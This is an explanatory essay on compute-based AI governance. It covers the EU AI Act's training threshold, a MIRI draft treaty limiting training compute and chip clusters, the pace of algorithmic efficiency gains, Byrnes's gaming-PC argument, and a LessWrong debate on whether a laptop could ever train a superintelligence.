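The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, about what Cannell estimates for GPT-4, because it presumes that such models could pose a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if it's similarly capable. The Act doesn't limit the size of training runs.

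Scher and his co-authors, who work at MIRI, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, though the paper acknowledges that neither country is worried enough to sign it yet.

| What the draft treaty limits | Threshold | Rule above the threshold |
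|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 1e22 FLOP | inspectors must approve it, and only listed methods are allowed |
| Training a new model | 1e24 FLOP | banned |
| Further training of an existing model | 1e23 FLOP | banned |
| Chips in one place or network | 16 H100-equivalents | must be in a registered, monitored site |

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a declared site and submit a register of the chips, with their locations and serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. The limit on cluster size supports the limits on training compute, because sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 1e22 FLOP and two years to reach 1e24.

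*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computing used to run AI as well as to train it. Law would set the caps, and security features built into AI chips, similar to those already in phones, would help enforce them. In 2026 US senator Bernie Sanders announced a simpler measure, a bill that would stop the construction of new data centres but leave existing ones running.

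### Which way a threshold should move

A fixed threshold goes out of date, and whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. A government that wants to watch only the most capable models has to raise it as training runs grow, while one that wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability has to lower it as algorithms improve. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold for better algorithms or more efficient hardware, so that it reflects the state of the art, and that wording could justify a change in either direction.

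The gap between the two purposes is already visible in DeepSeek-R1-0528, which is much stronger than the original GPT-4 but took an estimated 3.3e24 FLOP to train, a third of the EU's threshold. The draft treaty would have banned its training.

The treaty is meant to cover AI above a fixed level of danger, so its limits would have to fall as AI needed less computing power to reach that level. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower them immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the cluster limit might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents.

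Halving the limit would not help for long. The treaty proposal assumes that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. By the treaty's formula, an RTX 5090 gaming card counts as about 0.4 of an H100, so a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to one such card after 3.3 years. If the computation needed fell 16-fold a year, the median in Scher's own study of how fast developers catch up, it would take 1.3 years.

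The treaty therefore also restricts research into better AI algorithms. The paper calls this regrettable but necessary, because otherwise ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous and only draconian inspections could contain the danger. It estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Monitoring them seems much harder than counting chips. One good idea can also undo several years of careful adjustment. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. It concedes that its agreement would fail if an entirely different kind of AI succeeded with far less computing.

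### How long the largest developers stay ahead

Cheaper training helps large developers as well as small ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of getting more ability for each dollar of computing. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can train a better model on the same budget. A new ability, dangerous or not, therefore usually appears first at a large developer and spreads to smaller ones later.

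The model implies a simple formula for the delay. Suppose a large developer spends R times as much as a small one, and the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. If both have the same techniques and the small developer's budget stays constant, it catches up after

ln R / ln g years.

| Large developer spends | Cost falls 3-fold a year | Cost falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
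| 100 times as much | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 times as much | 8.4 years | 4 years |

Some of the paper's examples suggest rates near the lower one. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year. The company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 price, which would be a fall of about threefold a year.

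The delay gives governments and companies time to prepare for an ability they have already seen, for example by strengthening computer security or making laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay, even if the large developers stay as far ahead in ability. The delay gets longer if those developers increase their budgets faster than everyone else or keep their best techniques secret. At the threefold rate, a fivefold increase in the leader's spending adds about a year and a half.

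Publishing a model's weights immediately removes most of the delay, because nobody has to repeat the training. The rest of the delay lasts until other people have hardware that can run the model. Many companies already have the hardware for a model like Mistral Large 4, and a gaming card may be able to run an equally capable model within a few years.

Pilz and colleagues also describe cases in which large developers' lead stops mattering. Programs that read handwritten digits reached over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which more computing power could add almost nothing. If a dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, small developers will eventually be as dangerous as large ones. Large developers could still run more copies of their models for defence, but that may not be enough if attacking is easier than defending. In the paper's example, defenders with a very good protein model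 can't find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one.

Some risks also start below all of these thresholds. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 1e20 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the treaty's lowest limit. It shows that a specialised model can be very capable in biology without a large training run, though AlphaFold is not a weapon. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, so they still favour monitoring the biggest clusters. They warn that this may not be enough if AI lets individuals do great harm.

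### Byrnes on AI that fits in a gaming PC

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives governance as one of his main reasons for asking how much computing a human-level AI needs. If it needs thousands of high-end chips, he argues, some mixture of regulation, monitoring and self-interest might keep anyone from running a dangerous one. If one gaming PC is enough, as he thinks likely, the technology will be "abundant and ungovernable" without something like totalitarian surveillance. By early 2023, NVIDIA had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards, mostly to people with gaming PCs.

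Byrnes doubts that people with more powerful AI would protect everyone else from whatever people run at home. If a gaming PC can run a human-level AI, a data centre can run something far more intelligent, which its owners could use for defence. But they might fail to coordinate, find that defence is much harder than attack, or never seriously try. He compares this with gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thinks governments should ban it, and they have more than enough intelligent people and power to do so, but they haven't. He therefore cares whether an AI could cause a pandemic, even if stronger systems exist.

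The comparison is good evidence that powerful institutions can fail to act on a known danger. It is weaker evidence about what they would do after an AI had caused a disaster, or with much more capable AI advising them. But Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on them failing every time, since one pandemic would be enough.

The other objection is that only the first human-level systems matter. These will probably need the world's largest clusters, where governments can watch them. By the time anyone can run one at home, people will have helpful AI to advise them on how to respond. Byrnes replies that the first system may instead come from a start-up or a university group. He adds that even if helpful AI comes first, people still have to think now about what happens afterwards.

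The strength of this reply depends on how AI develops. If AI continues to improve mainly through larger training runs, the first dangerous system will probably appear at a large site, and rules based on computing will apply to it when they matter most. If Byrnes is right that a more brain-like method is still missing, those rules may not apply at all. His gaming PC estimate covers only running such an AI after a few years of refinement, so limits on training could still stop anyone from creating one if training took a large cluster. However, he has since guessed that one gaming GPU would be enough for training.

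### The chips already in place

Once somebody discovers a new method, everyone who knows it can use it on the chips they already own. AI researchers call this stock of existing hardware a "compute overhang". If one RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI, the cards NVIDIA had sold by early 2023 could run 130,000 copies.

Some people conclude it would be safer to discover the method early, because the longer the discovery takes, the more chips there will be, in more hands, and the faster AI could disrupt the world once it arrives. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sales three years from now would be about 16 times as high. Byrnes gives this argument very little weight because he thinks people already own enough chips for the overhang to be enormous.

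That is a strong reply to worries about whether anyone could contain the method. It's less convincing on speed, since a hundred million copies could change the world faster than a hundred thousand.

A ban on training also creates an overhang if the chips remain in use. The draft treaty allows chips to keep running so that people can go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that left the agreement might build a superintelligence quickly, while one that had to rebuild its chip industry first might need a decade or more. To limit the danger, the treaty would let the United States and China cap how many AI chips the world makes each year.

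### Could a laptop eventually be enough?

In 2026, people on the forum LessWrong argued about how long such controls could work. Adam Scholl had written that it's probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop. He still favoured banning AI data centres, because he thought present training methods were so wasteful that controls no more intrusive than those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, might delay superintelligence by years or even decades. But he expected someone to build one eventually unless governments adopted much more invasive controls, so people would still have to learn how to make one safe.

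His main critic agreed with "eventually" but thought it would take more than a hundred years. He argued that if better chips and algorithms were about to make laptops dangerous, society could stop improving them first. It could also use the decades before then to develop chips that protect their owners' privacy but block dangerous programs. He was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough, because he didn't expect independent researchers to get there soon.

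Others thought a century was far too long. One commenter estimated that in 10 to 15 years, people could train models better than today's best on hardware that barely counted as a data centre. The critic agreed that present rates of progress would lead to this, but argued that nobody has to let those rates continue.

Much of the disagreement was about where new ideas come from. Nick Tarleton thought somebody might find a much more efficient kind of AI through theory alone, though he didn't claim it would run on a laptop. Cutting off investment wouldn't necessarily prevent such a discovery. The critic conceded that a sudden breakthrough was the big uncertainty in his argument, and said it might justify giving up some civil liberties once governments had taken the easier steps.

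The nuclear comparison only partly supports him. Governments stop people from developing new ways to make weapons-grade uranium, but another commenter pointed out that basic physics research that might one day make this easier is legal and freely published. If AI rules worked the same way, they would stop the large projects at the end of a line of research but not the early theory.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could train a superintelligence from scratch on a laptop. The brain learns efficiently partly because evolution prepared it over a very long time, and an AI that starts from random numbers lacks that preparation. But the commenter thought someone could plausibly gather pieces that others had already computed and finish the training on a laptop in weeks or months. Published models might serve as such pieces, since they contain the results of large training runs.

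### Rules for ordinary computers

The critic's plan for safer chips would extend AI rules to hardware people own at home. He suggested that AI chips costing more than about $1,000 should run only signed code, meaning programs that an approved authority has certified. He didn't think this would change anyone's life much, since iPhones and game consoles already work similarly.

Tarleton replied that this would restrict far more people than nuclear controls do. Phone makers also chose these restrictions themselves, and anyone who dislikes them can buy an unrestricted computer. Tarleton saw less of a problem if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted and only a few chipmakers had to comply. But dangerous AI may not always need special chips. In 2019 Chen and colleagues trained one kind of neural network 3.5 times faster on a 44-core general-purpose processor than on a leading NVIDIA GPU. The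 method works only when few of the network's units are active at a time, and developers haven't widely adopted it. The draft treaty allows for such cases by counting any hardware that people can effectively use for AI.

Timing is also a problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a government's attempts to break them would take two to five years to develop. Replacing existing chips might then take about four more years, though they think modifying old ones could be quicker. If the treaty's cluster limit fell threefold each year, it would reach a single gaming card before most of that work was finished. Chips with these controls would arrive in time only if algorithmic progress had already slowed.

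### What an end to transistor scaling would change

Part of the critic's plan may happen without any policy, since chips are getting harder to improve. One commenter roughly estimated that today's laptops run at 1e13 FLOP/s and a large training cluster at 1e20 FLOP/s, which makes a laptop ten million times slower. The table uses these figures to estimate the plan's benefit. It shows how long it would be before a laptop could complete one of today's large training runs in the same time as the cluster, taking "improving" to mean that chips double in efficiency every 2.7 years.

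| Computation needed for a given ability | Chips keep improving | Chips stop improving now |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | never | never |
| falls 3-fold a year | 12 years | 15 years |
| falls 16-fold a year | 5.3 years | 5.8 years |

The top row supports the critic's argument even more strongly than he claimed. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for CMOS, a 145-watt laptop would do about 4e16 FLOP/s, which is still more than 2,000 times too slow. If algorithms stopped improving, this physical limit would keep the laptop too slow even without a ban on better chips.

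If algorithms continue to improve, the end of transistor scaling hardly helps. It delays the date when a laptop would be enough by about three years at the slower rate and six months at the faster one. Even those delays assume that chips stop improving today. On imec's roadmap, chips keep improving until about 2041, by which time the threefold trend in algorithms would have closed the gap by itself. These dates are very uncertain, because no measured trend covers a ten-million-fold saving and nobody knows whether today's clusters could train a superintelligence at all. But the comparison between the columns doesn't depend much on the size of the gap, because algorithms have been improving much faster than chips.

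A lack of computing power could also slow progress in algorithms, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. A forecaster who works on the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, used it to test what would happen if the computing used for training and experiments stopped growing. Stopping growth at the start of 2027 delayed the full automation of AI programming from 2030 to 2039. Stopping growth two years later delayed automation only to 2031, because developers already had most of the computing they needed. Physical limits on transistors wouldn't have this effect on their own, because companies could still buy more chips.

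The end of transistor scaling would make some rules easier to maintain. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would keep allowing roughly the same number of chips, and a gaming card would not become as powerful as a small cluster is today. But people would keep their old chips longer, which would slow the spread of new ones with safety features.
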